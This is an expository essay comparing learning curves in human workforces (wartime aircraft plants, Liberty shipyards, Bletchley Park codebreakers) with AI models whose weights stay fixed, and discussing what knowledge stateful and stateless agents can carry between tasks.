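# Learning Curves in Human Workforces and in AI Instances with Fixed Weights

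## What a learning curve is and what it means for a model to have fixed weights

A learning curve shows how the cost or time of an organization's next unit of work changes with its cumulative experience at the task. A factory that keeps building the same airplane needs fewer labor hours for each new one, and the decline is often regular enough for managers to plan budgets and deliveries around it.

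Most AI models in use today have fixed weights, which means that the numbers that determine their behavior do not change after training and release, however much work the models do. A company can run thousands of copies of one model side by side. Does a workforce of these copies lose the gain that human teams get from experience? If it loses only part of the gain, which part?

### Wright's formula

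The usual formula goes back to T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, who published his graphs of airplane costs in 1936. On logarithmic scales the points fell along a straight line, as Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts. A straight line on such scales corresponds to a power law:

hours for unit n = (hours for unit 1) × n^(−b)

The exponent b determines how fast the hours fall as output grows. When cumulative output doubles from n to 2n, the hours are multiplied by 2^(−b), whatever the value of n. This factor is the progress ratio, the fraction to which unit cost falls with each doubling. A lower progress ratio therefore means faster learning, which confuses many readers.

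The classic figure for aircraft is 80%. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) explains that the fourth plane took 80% of the direct labor of the second, the eighth 80% of the fourth, and the hundredth 80% of the fiftieth. Setting 2^(−b) equal to 0.8 gives b ≈ 0.32, so the hundredth plane takes 100^(−0.32), or about 23%, of the hours of the first. Much of that fall comes early, since the tenth plane already needs less than half the hours of the first, and each doubling takes twice as many planes as the one before.

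| Progress ratio | b | Unit 10 | Unit 100 | Unit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 48% | 23% | 11% |
| 85% | 0.23 | 58% | 34% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 100% (no learning) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Hours for each unit as a share of the hours for unit 1.*

Sources disagree about what Wright was measuring. Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues (2025), in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?*, credit him with a rule about the cumulative average, meaning the mean hours over all the units built so far. They trace the rule about individual units to a 1947 study by J. R. Crawford. Mishina instead reads Wright as estimating the cost of the Nth airplane. The equation looks the same under both readings but gives different answers. If the *average* over the first hundred planes has dropped to 23% of the first plane's hours, the hundredth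 plane takes only about 15%. American defense cost analysts mostly use the unit version, and so does the table.

### Starting level, rate of learning and retention

When people say that a team "learns fast", they may be describing any of three separate quantities: how good it was at the start, how quickly it improved, or how much it kept of what it had learned.

The starting level is the hours for unit 1. Hirschmann found that it varied greatly with the complexity of the product, while the rate of learning was much the same for fighters, bombers and transports, with a progress ratio of about 80%. The rate did vary with the share of the work that people did by hand. He put the ratio at 80% when labor was three quarters assembly and one quarter machine work, about 85% when the split was even, and about 90% when three quarters was machine work.

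A hypothetical example shows why level and rate need to be kept separate. Suppose a human team needs 100 hours for its first unit and follows an 80% curve, while an AI workforce needs 30 hours for every unit. The AI workforce is faster at first, but by the 43rd unit the human team takes less time per unit, and after roughly 130 units it has also spent fewer hours in total. Finding these crossover points requires both the hours for the first unit and the learning rates.

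Level and rate also affect each other. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, reports a Boeing study's argument that heavy planning and tooling before production begins will cut the hours for the first unit but also flatten the curve, because less remains to be improved. He also describes a variant of the formula from the Stanford Research Institute that replaces n with n + B, where B is experience carried over from similar products, expressed as an equivalent number of units. Colasuonno found authors divided on how widely the variant was used, and one of them reported that the institute had dropped it because the right value of B was hard to determine. The variant is still helpful for thinking about a worker who arrives already skilled. With B at 99 and an 80% curve, the first unit takes only 23% of the hours a complete novice would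 need. The second unit takes only 0.3% less time than the first, and the time per unit falls by a fifth only after another hundred units. A trained AI model arrives with a great deal of general experience of this kind, so a small early improvement on the job is weak evidence that it cannot learn there.

Wright's formula has no term for retention. The number n counts every unit ever built, including those built years ago by people who have since left. But Hirschmann's aircraft data show hours jumping after a long halt or a change of model, then dropping quickly back toward the old line. The industry called this common pattern a "scallop". Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, studied the same effect in individuals. Paid subjects spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical apparatus, then repeated the task up to 114 days later. How much they had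 learned and how long they had been away together explained 71% of the variation in how much time they lost. The loss did not appear to depend on how fast they had learned. The study had only 31 usable subjects and a narrow task, but its result is a good reason to measure retention separately instead of inferring it from the slope.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* that the knowledge organizations gain through production depreciates rapidly, so cumulative output overstates what a firm still knows. The better measure is the knowledge stock, which is accumulated experience minus what has been lost. This loss is called organizational forgetting.

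### Individual and organizational learning

Psychologists were drawing learning curves for individuals decades before Wright's paper. A firm's curve differs from an individual's more than the shared name suggests. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve, and economists still dispute how much of the historical decline in costs was due to learning. Colasuonno similarly preferred "progress curve" because "learning curve" suggests that the workers did all the learning.

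Wright's list of causes, which Mishina quotes, mixes the two kinds of learning. One cause is the growing proficiency of the workman, which is individual learning and is lost to the organization when the worker leaves. Another is the "ability to use less skilled labor" as tooling and standardization advance. In this case the organization improves, although the average worker's skill may fall. A new hire on the thousandth airplane knows no more than a new hire on the first did, but works with better jigs, clearer drawings and a sequence of operations that has already been debugged.

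Hirschmann found an even purer case in oil refining, where equipment that does not learn does much of the work. In 1951 the world's fluid catalytic cracking units, which break heavy oil into lighter products, had a combined design capacity of 1.2 million barrels a day but processed as much as 1.6 million. Operators had learned to use the safety margins in the design, and engineers had removed bottlenecks one by one. For one such unit, the time to process a given quantity of oil fell along a curve of about 90%.

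A workforce of AI copies that never change cannot store experience in the equivalent of a worker's long-term memory and skill, but it may still be able to store experience in the equivalent of a factory's jigs and drawings.

### What is fixed and what can still change

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A large model has billions of them. During training, software runs the model on text and tasks, measures its errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. The developer then stops training and releases the model. A model has fixed weights if they do not change while it is in use. The computer reads the weights to turn input text into output text but does not alter them, so they are the same after ten thousand bug fixes as before the first.

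An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context, which is the text available to that copy. The context includes the user's request, any standing instructions, the documents and command results the instance has retrieved, and its own earlier output. The context window is the limit on how much of this text the model can take into account at once. A session is one continuous stretch of work on one context. A new session starts without the previous session's text unless software or a person adds it.

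Two instances with the same weights, context, tools and files behave alike, apart from the randomness in how models choose their words. Any difference between an "experienced" instance and a new one with the same weights must therefore come from the text they receive or the tools and files they can use. Improvement that comes from the context window alone is called in-context learning.

In one task from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an agent, which is a model that can take actions such as running commands, answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. An agent that can still see its earlier work can look up the price formats once and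 reuse what it found, while an agent that starts each question afresh has to rediscover them every time. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, making some of the accumulated knowledge wrong, so agents are also penalized for relying on outdated knowledge.

Asawa and colleagues call a system stateful if it has access to its experience from earlier problems, and stateless if it has access only to the current one. (They use "instance" to mean a single problem, not a running copy.) A stateless system therefore cannot improve from one problem to the next. If the problems are equally hard, its learning curve matches the bottom row of the table above, with a progress ratio of 100%. It may still improve *within* a problem, by trying something, reading the error message and trying again, but it carries none of that improvement over to the next problem.

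The benchmark measures what experience adds by subtracting a system's stateless score from its stateful score on the same problem. This difference, called the gain, separates learning from initial ability, which raw scores do not do. A strong model that learns nothing can outscore a weaker one that improves a lot. For comparisons across tasks, the benchmark also divides the gain by the room for improvement, which is the difference between the maximum score and the stateless score. This addresses the problem that the Boeing argument raised for factories, that a good start leaves less to gain.

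A good deal can carry over from one task to the next while the weights stay fixed. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran research agents, AI systems that plan, run and interpret experiments with little human help, with and without this carryover. The stateful agent kept its conversation history, files, code and experimental results between tasks, while the stateless one started each task with a new session and an empty workspace. Tools and instructions can change as well. An agent can write a script that reduces an hour of data cleaning to a single command, and every later instance with access to the script benefits, even with no record of how it was written. A manager who notices the same mistake in many sessions can add a line to the standing instructions of all copies at once. Memory systems, which store text outside the model and return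 it to later sessions, automate part of this carryover.

None of these can change how the model responds to a given text. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of graph, a note can warn it, but the tendency remains in the weights and returns whenever the note is missing or the model doesn't follow it. Notes also have to share a limited context window, and some skills may be hard to put into words. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in AI agents to include changes to the stored material around the model, changes to the weights, or both. The weights can also be updated during use, but the model then no longer has fixed weights.

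This matters for plans to hand AI research to large numbers of instances, including alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Human scientists carry code, methods and lessons from one project to the next, as Qin and colleagues observe, whereas most tests of research agents start a new session for every problem. If research followed an 80% curve, which it may well not, a thousand similar projects done in sequence would take about as many hours as 159 first projects, while a stateless workforce would need the hours of a thousand. Running a thousand instances at once does not avoid the problem, because each begins without the others' results, and even perfect sharing helps only once some of them have something to share. In alignment research, losing these lessons could do more harm than the extra hours. It is often hard to tell whether a result in that field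 is right, so knowing which experiments turned out to be misleading is especially valuable, and copies that share the same weights are likely to be misled in the same way until somebody passes the lesson on.

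## How much aircraft factories and shipyards gained from experience

How much an AI workforce loses by starting every task afresh depends on how much human workforces gain from experience. The most detailed records come from American war production in the 1940s, when factories and shipyards built thousands of nearly identical airplanes and ships and the government tracked their labor hours. Output grew so fast that a plant could double its experience many times in three years. Hours per unit fell steeply, but experience was not the only possible cause.

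### Hours per airplane

Wright had little data. Mishina notes that one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40. Wartime production provided far longer series. The economist Armen Alchian studied twenty-two wartime airframe factories and found strong declines in hours, but also that the learning curve did not reliably predict a plant's hours.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, took 124 series of monthly aircraft data from the Army Air Forces compilation that Alchian had used. Adding ships and Ford motor vehicles brought the total to 152 series. When they compared hours per unit with experience alone, hours fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience, the same 80% progress ratio that Wright had reported. Individual plants and products varied widely around that average, partly because of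 real differences in learning and partly because many of the series are short and therefore noisy.

Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built nearly all of the company's B-17 heavy bombers, improved faster than most. The five airframes it delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. The simple curve that Mishina fitted to these data has an exponent of 0.47, or a progress ratio of 72%. The price the government paid fell by only 40%. The first B-17E cost it $242,200, and it was still paying $144,824 when it bought the last B-17G. Materials made up most of the cost of an airplane, so a progress ratio for labor hours is a poor guide to total cost.

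### Hours per ship

The Liberty ship was a standard welded cargo vessel. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years, the largest production run of any ship design up to then. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) collected the labor hours for the four largest yards from government archives.

| Yard | Liberty ships built | First ship | Record ship | Last ship | Implied progress ratio |
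|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 336 | 1,735 | 406 | 475 | 86% |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 1,164 | 302 | 352 | 87% |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 1,199 | 412 | 465 | 89% |
| Oregon | 330 | 1,058 | 294 | 530 | 92% |

*Labor hours in thousands. The last column is a rough calculation from the first and last ships alone.*

At each of these yards, the last ship took more hours than the record ship (80% more at Oregon), so the implied ratios understate how much the yards had improved at their best. Allen Searle, who first brought the Liberty figures to economists' attention in 1945, used data for individual yards and found that hours fell by 12% to 24% with each doubling, which corresponds to progress ratios of 88% to 76%. Lafond and colleagues point out that Searle also found the rate differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management had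 a large effect on it.

The economist Leonard Rapping turned these figures into the standard case for learning by doing. In 1965 he pooled data from fifteen yards and fitted an equation of this form:

monthly output = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

W is the number of ways, the berths where a yard assembles its hulls. L is hours of labor, Y is the yard's cumulative output, and the term with t allows for steady improvement over calendar time. If γ is above zero, a yard that has built more ships produces more with the same labor and ways. Rapping's estimates of γ averaged 0.23. Each doubling of cumulative output was associated with 11% to 34% more output, equivalent to progress ratios between 90% and 75%. Calendar time had no significant effect once cumulative output was in the equation.

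Robert Lucas, a leading theorist of economic growth, later called the Liberty data "the best evidence I know of" on the subject and praised "the cleanness of the experiment". But Rapping had urged "extreme caution" in reading his regressions because he had no direct figures for capital. Thompson remarks that most people who cited Rapping ignored the warning.

### New capital and cracked hulls at Calship

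The number of ways at a yard hardly changed over time, so Rapping's equation treated capital as nearly constant. Thompson found the investment records for Calship, the California Shipbuilding Corporation in Los Angeles. In January and April 1941 the Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of the program, approved $9.1 million for fourteen ways and supporting buildings. That was a third of what it eventually approved for the yard. Much of the later money went on prefabrication buildings, automatic welding equipment and larger cranes, which let workers assemble bigger sections on the ground before lifting them onto the hull.

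Capital and experience rose closely together, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms, so their effects are hard to separate. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to Calship alone, cumulative output had a coefficient of 0.30. When he replaced cumulative output with cumulative capital spending, the coefficient was 0.34. An economist who had only the output data would have credited experience with gains that may have come from cranes and other equipment.

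Shipyards also gained some of their speed by letting quality slip. In January 1943 the one-day-old tanker *Schenectady* split in two at its dock in calm water. By June 1946, 103 Liberty vessels had suffered fractures serious enough to sink or endanger them, and another 291 had less serious ones. Investigators found poor supervision and some fraud. A few welders on bonus pay had laid unfused electrodes in the grooves between plates and covered them with a thin weld.

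At Calship, 63 of 306 standard Liberty ships eventually cracked, and Thompson compared each ship's labor hours with its later record. For ships begun before May 1943, a fall in direct labor from 1.25 million to 350,000 hours raised the estimated chance of a fracture during an average period of war service from about zero to almost one in three. Design changes that spring cut the risk for the fastest-built ships to about one in ten. The fractures explain little of the fall in hours. Thompson converted repairs and lost service into labor hours, which never came to more than 3% of the labor in the first ship. He guessed at the cost of a fracture, but found that much higher or lower figures made little difference.

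Thompson then divided the whole fall in hours at Calship among its causes. Work on the first ships began before the yard was finished, so he attributed the entire 45% fall over the first twenty ships to the yard's completion. Over the rest of the program, new capital accounted for a 70% reduction in hours, and growth in the workforce offset part of it. On average, only about 5% of the reduction remained unexplained. He concluded that his accounting left "no room for learning by doing".

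That conclusion is stronger than the method can support. An 87% learning curve would also produce a 45% fall over twenty ships, but Thompson's accounting assumes that no learning took place in this period. He had some reason to assume this, because hours varied erratically until workers laid the twenty-first keel in January 1942, and that ship took 119 days to build, compared with 157 for the one before. But an unfinished yard and an inexperienced workforce would both have slowed the early ships, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

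The estimate for the later ships relies on rough figures for the capital in use at any moment. Thompson corrected for the errors by predicting capital from cumulative output and the calendar date, which works only if cumulative output has no direct effect on hours. If the yard was learning, this method attributes the effect of learning to capital. His estimate that 1% more capital cut hours by 1.6% is large enough to suggest that this happened.

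Some of the investment may also have resulted from experience. Admiral Howard Vickery, who oversaw the program for the Maritime Commission, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Thompson countered that the major additions at Calship followed new orders, such as those after Pearl Harbor and after the heavy losses to torpedoes in the spring of 1942. The timing supports his explanation of why the money arrived, but it is weaker evidence of how managers knew which cranes and welding machines to buy.

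Thompson was more moderate in the journal version of the same work, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), where he concluded that the estimated rate of learning is sensitive to the capital data and that part of the measured gain came from reduced quality. Lafond and colleagues read the article as showing that earlier authors had largely overestimated learning and that most of the improvement in labor productivity came from capital.

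The Boeing plant gives a cleaner measure of how far an estimated learning rate can drop when other variables are added. When Mishina added capital per worker and the monthly rate of output to the simple curve, the exponent on cumulative output fell from 0.47 to 0.29. The progress ratio rose from 72% to 82%, so about two fifths of the apparent learning effect disappeared. When he also added the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far, the exponent fell to 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. He concluded that learning came from having to exceed the plant's previous limits, and that repetition alone contributed little. When Boeing cut production in the last months of 1944, hours per airframe rose to 21,357 even though cumulative output was still growing. Mishina concedes that the plant's conversion to a newer bomber, the B-29, may have caused some of that rise.

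### Reverse causation and the passage of time

Even with better measures of capital, two deeper problems affect almost every learning curve. First, when costs fall, prices usually fall too, customers buy more, and cumulative output grows faster. The lower costs then cause the gain in experience, rather than result from it. Second, costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a firm's own experience, such as better materials and ideas from other industries. Because cumulative output rises steadily over time, the estimated effect of experience includes these savings too.

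The economist William Nordhaus put both problems into one formula, which Lafond and colleagues set out. Suppose output grows at a steady percentage rate. Someone who plots cost against cumulative output will then measure

apparent exponent = (a + b × d) / (d + a × ε)

where b is the true learning exponent, a is the rate at which cost falls for outside reasons, d is the rate at which demand grows on its own, and ε is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If a is zero, the formula gives b, the right answer. Now let b be zero, so that experience teaches nothing. If outside progress cuts cost by 3% a year and demand grows by 10% a year regardless of price, the apparent exponent is 0.3, a progress ratio of 81%. If demand grows only because the price falls, the apparent exponent is 1/ε, and with ε at 3 the progress ratio comes out at 79%. Either way the chart shows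 Wright's famous curve with no learning behind it.

Thompson made the same point in his 2012 review with a simulation in which cost depended only on time and on random shocks that faded slowly. When he allowed demand to respond to price, he still found an apparent effect of experience. He also noted that only one of Wright's three explanations for falling cost is clearly organizational learning, since the other two fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. The distinction mattered in practice because the Boston Consulting Group built a business on the claim that costs fall by 20% to 30% every time accumulated production doubles, without limit. Thompson accepted that the relationship between cost and cumulative output is among the best-documented in economics, but he argued that there is too little direct evidence to infer an organizational learning curve from it.

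The usual remedy, adding a time trend to the regression, tends to fail because experience and time move together. During the war, the armed forces bought what the fighting required, largely regardless of price. Production rose sharply, leveled off and then fell, so experience no longer tracked the calendar so closely. Lafond and colleagues used this to separate the two effects in three sets of data. They related changes in cost to changes in experience, which gives a somewhat slower learning rate than their first estimate of 80%.

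| Data | Progress ratio, experience alone | Progress ratio with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours, 152 series | 84% | 86% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 military products | 93% | 96% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 88% | 93% | 54% |

*Progress ratios calculated from the exponents that Lafond and colleagues report.*

They concluded that experience and outside progress each account for roughly half of the decline in cost. The labor data provide the strongest evidence that experience has a substantial effect, and that estimate holds up under different statistical methods. The contract data provide much weaker evidence. When each branch has its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience disappears, although the margin of error is wide.

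The split is also less clean than the word "outside" suggests. In the labor data, the time trend alone cuts hours by about 23% a year, far more than general technological progress does in normal times. Some of that trend probably reflects new equipment and managers' own efforts to reorganize the work. The effect of "experience" likewise includes anything that grew with a product's cumulative output, such as research and capital specific to that product. Thompson's 1997 draft describes a study of more than a thousand products at a specialty chemicals firm, in which differences in learning rates came mostly from research on production processes. The firm directed that research toward products it already made in volume.

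War removes reverse causation only at the level of the whole program, because procurement officers had good reason to send orders to the plants that were doing best. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found clear signs of this in standard regressions on 61 aircraft plants, including productivity trends that began before the increases in output that were supposed to explain them. Ilzetzki therefore looked for changes in demand unrelated to a particular plant's performance. For a plant that made fighters, he used the number of fighters that all the other plants were building, since the choice between fighters and bombers depended on military strategy.

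Each additional 1% of demand still raised productivity, measured in a way that accounts for the capital in use as well as the labor, by about a third of a percent in the average plant. The gain over the following year was 60% to 100% larger in plants that had been running close to capacity at the start of the war. These plants moved from custom work to production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism in check. Ilzetzki's result is good evidence that making more airplanes made plants more productive. Like Mishina's, it also suggests that much of the learning was a deliberate response to pressure, which a count of past units measures only indirectly.

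### Rising output without new investment

Defenders of learning by doing answer the argument about capital by pointing to plants where productivity kept rising with almost no new investment. The usual example is the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per hour of labor rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years. The Swedish economist Erik Lundberg named this the "Horndal effect", and Kenneth Arrow used it in 1962 to introduce his theory of learning by doing.

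The case shows that productivity can grow without new capital. It is much weaker evidence that experience caused the growth, because the effects of experience and calendar time are almost impossible to tell apart in a single plant with a steady yearly gain. The gain was also modest by wartime standards. A gain of 2% a year for fifteen years reduces the hours per ton by about a quarter, while Calship's hours per ship fell by almost three quarters in three years.

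The economic historian Paul David found a Horndal effect in a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, between 1834 and 1856, and attributed it to learning. William Lazonick and Thomas Brush re-examined the mill in 1985 and concluded, as Thompson summarizes them, that much of the productivity growth may have come from harder work. The labor force had become less organized, and managers had used their power to demand more effort. The same could be true of any plant whose records cover machines and hours but not how hard people worked.

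Boeing's Plant No. 2 is a better example than Horndal because its records are so detailed. Mishina found no investment in productive capacity after May 1942, apart from some leased feeder plants that added a tenth to the floor space. Boeing had equipped the factory to build 75 bombers a month, but in March 1944 the factory delivered 362, with fewer direct workers than two years earlier. Design changes had made the airplane more complicated to assemble, and Mishina found no reports of declining quality. Neither capital investment nor the kind of corner-cutting that cracked the Liberty ships can explain an improvement of this size.

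Ford's production of the M-20 armored car peaked at 400 vehicles a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet Lafond and colleagues show that hours per vehicle kept falling. If economies of scale had been the main reason hours fell, hours should have risen when output dropped, as they did at Boeing. Lafond and colleagues say that Boeing's experience during the cutback does not generalize to their data as a whole.

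### The share that experience can claim

In the raw wartime figures, labor hours fell by around 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and by between 12% and 28% at most individual plants and yards. Allowing for a time trend reduces the average to about 14%. Allowing for capital reduces it further, though nobody has measured by how much across the whole range of plants. At Boeing, where the simple curve was unusually steep, Mishina still found a fall of 18% per doubling after allowing for capital and the rate of output, but almost none once he included the plant's previous peak output. The full cost of military products fell by only 4% to 7% per doubling after allowing for time.

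A reasonable estimate is that experience itself cut labor hours by about 10% with each doubling of cumulative output, a progress ratio of 90%, though anything from 85% to 95% is defensible. At 90%, the hundredth unit takes more than twice the hours that Wright's 80% curve implies. An estimate closer to 85% is reasonable if new equipment counts as learning, on the ground that experience taught managers what to buy, and one closer to 95% is reasonable if the gains came mainly from wartime pressure.

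## Learning from experience at Bletchley Park and in research laboratories

A progress ratio makes sense only if building the hundredth unit is much the same job as building the first, which was roughly true of bombers and Liberty ships. Codebreakers and scientists seldom do the same job twice, because nobody needs to solve a message a second time and a laboratory usually learns little from rerunning an old experiment. If experience helps in this kind of work, it has to help with problems the team has never seen.

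Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center in the Second World War, is a favorite example of people learning fast under pressure. Copeland's *Enigma* puts its staff at about thirty in September 1939 and almost 9,000 by 1945. Organization theorists came to it late. Grey's *Decoding Organization* draws on archives and oral history, and Lamont's review of the book, *From Bletchley Park to NICE* (2012), calls Bletchley Park "strangely under studied as an organisation". The best figures on its progress come from histories that the codebreakers wrote for internal use, and from historians who have studied them.

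### What the codebreakers got better at

Most of the work described here concerned Enigma, the machine German forces used to encipher their radio messages. Operators set it up according to a key that usually changed every day. The key specified which rotors, or wired wheels, to insert, their order, the position of the ring on each rotor, and which letters to join on a plugboard. Everyone on a network used the same key, so a codebreaker who found it could read most of that network's messages for the day. Hut 6 worked on the army and air force networks and Hut 8 on the naval ones. The daily key is a convenient unit to count because each key is new but comes from the same kind of machine.

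Hut 6's output rose steeply. *The History of Hut 6*, an internal record, lists 79 breaks (solved keys) in one month of 1941, 241 in a month of mid-1942, 412 in mid-1943 and 945 in the summer of 1944. For Bletchley as a whole, Copeland reports about 39,000 deciphered Enigma messages a month in 1942 and 84,000 by the autumn of 1943. Some popular figures are much higher. The foreword to Welchman's memoir, *The Hut Six Story*, gives a figure of some 4,000 signals broken a day at Bletchley by 1941, three times Copeland's rate for 1942.

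For speed, the naval record is more detailed.

| Traffic | Time to solve | What Hut 8 had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, 23 April 1940 | 18 days | Captured plugboard settings |
| Dolphin, 8 May 1940 | About six months | A new statistical method, Banburismus |
| Dolphin, June–July 1941 | As little as an hour | Captured lists of daily keys |
| Dolphin, from August 1941 | Up to about 36 hours | Its own methods and a few machines |
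| Shark, February to mid-December 1942 | No current solutions | No up-to-date weather codebook |
| Shark, March–June 1943 | 90 of 112 days solved, some over a week late | A captured book of short signals |
| Shark, from September 1943 | Usually within 24 hours | Machines built for four rotors |

*Dolphin was the main naval network. Shark served the U-boats in the Atlantic. Compiled mainly from Erskine (2008), in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, and Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*.*

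The rows mostly describe different jobs. The one-hour solutions of 1941 are the least impressive as codebreaking, since Hut 8 was reading the settings from captured lists. But the staff learned what naval messages looked like from reading those two months of decrypted German, and Erskine credits that knowledge for their ability to break Dolphin from August without captured keys. Patrick Mahon, who worked in Hut 8 and wrote its history, thought that the battle was won by the summer and that what remained was "perfecting methods, of gaining experience, and of obtaining and above all of training staff".

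Alan Turing's method, Banburismus, reduced the machine time Hut 8 needed to find a key. Hut 8 first needed a crib, a correct guess at the German text behind part of a message, and a machine called a bombe tested rotor positions against it. Naval operators chose three rotors from eight, which gives 336 possible orders. A bombe could run about 50 a day, so a full search on one machine took almost a week. Banburismus shortened the list before the bombe started. Two messages that begin at nearby rotor positions pass through the same positions for part of their length. When a clerk slides one message along the other to the right offset, their letters match more often than they would by chance, because German uses some letters far more than others. Clerks scored every offset from −25 to +25 and added up the evidence from many pairs until they could tell which rotors were in two of the three slots.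 According to Erskine, this left between three and sixty orders to test. One bombe could test that many in between an hour and a half and 29 hours.

Turing had the idea in 1939, but it took until November 1940 to produce a solution. The first attempt on a bombe gave 256 possible answers, all of them wrong. The staff who ran the machine eventually asked a junior cryptanalyst to explain what he was trying to do, and then fitted a special circuit that solved the problem.

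People wrote down much of what they learned. When Joan Clarke joined in June 1940, she started checking bombe results after only a very sketchy introduction to Enigma. Later that year Turing wrote a treatise that Copeland thinks was a kind of training manual, and Hut 6 had a training syllabus by the spring or summer of 1943. *Home Waters Enigma* (1943), by an unknown writer, describes the whole procedure for finding a Dolphin key. Codebreakers also read large numbers of old decrypts and kept careful records of phrases that might recur. A punched-card section indexed each day's naval traffic to find repeated groups of letters, using about 75,000 cards for 500 messages.

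### More machines, captured papers and German mistakes

Breaks rose twelvefold, from 79 a month to 945, but the number of bombes grew even faster. Copeland counts five bombes in June 1941, fifteen that November and around 200 by the end of the war, in addition to about 125 that the US Navy ran in Washington. *Mechanising the Information War* reports that the staff kept growing until the final months and that the agency mechanized many of its key processes. Output per machine is therefore a better test of learning than total output.

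Hut 6 ran between 3,700 and 6,100 jobs a month on its standard bombes in mid-1943, and between 12,000 and 14,600 in the summer of 1944. That comes to nine to fifteen jobs per break in 1943 and thirteen to fifteen in 1944, so each break took at least as much machine time as before. These counts leave out hand solutions and work on American machines. In the meantime the Germans had made the keys harder to break with new plugboard attachments and a rewirable reflector, and Hut 6 was attacking networks it had earlier left alone. Keeping the number of jobs per break roughly level under those conditions took some learning, though nobody can say how much.

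Running the bombes was much closer to factory work, and the gain is easier to see. From the monthly totals in *The History of Hut 6*, each working machine averaged about 37 runs a day in September 1943 and 51 in December 1944. The history credits better communication between sections and the logging of every delay, which showed people where to change their routines. The mix of jobs also changed, with Hut 8's share falling from 12% to 1%, so some of the 39% improvement may not have come from practice.

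German mistakes mattered at least as much as skill on some networks. In 1942 several concentration camps were sending Berlin a short daily report in a simple number code. Hut 6 noticed that the code was derived from the day's plugboard settings on the SS network it called Orange, so solving the code revealed part of that day's Orange key. From May 1942 to January 1943 Hut 6 broke Orange on an average of 19 days a month. Then the SS moved the reports to landlines, which the British could not intercept, and the average fell to 7 days a month over the next seven months. Hut 6 still knew as much about Orange as before, but it no longer had the reports, and the bombe time needed to make up for their loss went to networks of more military importance.

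The same staff were ingenious at finding new cribs. One SS weather report from Krakow ended with the times of sunrise and sunset, so the codebreakers looked up the times in the *Nautical Almanac* and had about fifty letters of likely text. Later the Germans left the times out. The *History of Hut 6* remarks that "all cribs are mortal", and this kind of experience did go out of date quickly.

Captured documents had a similar effect on naval codebreaking. Hut 8 could use Banburismus only if it had the current tables that the Germans used to disguise the starting positions of their messages. When new tables took effect at the end of November 1941, Hut 8 could not use the method until a captured set arrived on 1 January. This month-long delay did not depend on how practiced the staff were.

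Any progress ratio for Bletchley would be close to meaningless, because machines, captures and mistakes were all changing at once. But experience clearly had large effects at particular points, such as the move from captured keys to independent solutions in August 1941.

### The loss of the U-boat cipher in 1942

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor, on a separate network, and Hut 8 could no longer read their traffic. The same staff had been breaking Dolphin in a day or two. They had even worked out the new rotor's wiring in December, before it entered general use.

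The fourth rotor did not turn during a message, but it could start in any of 26 positions, so the new machine was equivalent to 26 different machines. Banburismus had worked with about 300 messages a day. It now needed 26 times as many, or 7,800, and no network using the new machine ever came near that number. A bombe search that took 17 hours on the old machine would have taken 442 hours, or eighteen days. Both obstacles might have mattered less with good cribs. Hut 8's main source of cribs had been the weather reports that U-boats sent in a short code, but the Germans had replaced the codebook twelve days earlier.

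Most of what Hut 8 knew still worked on other problems. Hut 8 kept reading Dolphin, which still used the three-rotor machine, and the section in Hut 10 kept breaking the German weather cipher. Using weather reports as cribs was also still a sound plan, and needed only the current codebook. British sailors took one from the sinking *U-559* on 30 October 1942, and two of them drowned trying to recover more. The book reached Hut 8 on 24 November. On 13 December the codebreakers could read the U-boat cipher again, because they found that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the four-rotor machine behave exactly like the three-rotor one.

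When the Germans changed the weather codebook again in March 1943, Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that Shark might be unreadable for months. The codebreakers were reading it again within nine days because they had switched to the short reports that U-boats sent when they sighted a convoy. They guessed the text of these reports from their knowledge of earlier ones and of the ships' positions.

Learning explains part of the difference between ten months and nine days, because nobody could have made those guesses without having studied many earlier messages. But Hut 8 also had the codebook for sighting reports, captured from the same U-boat. Erskine believes that without the captured books Hut 8 could not have broken Shark before four-rotor bombes arrived in June 1943, and perhaps not even then.

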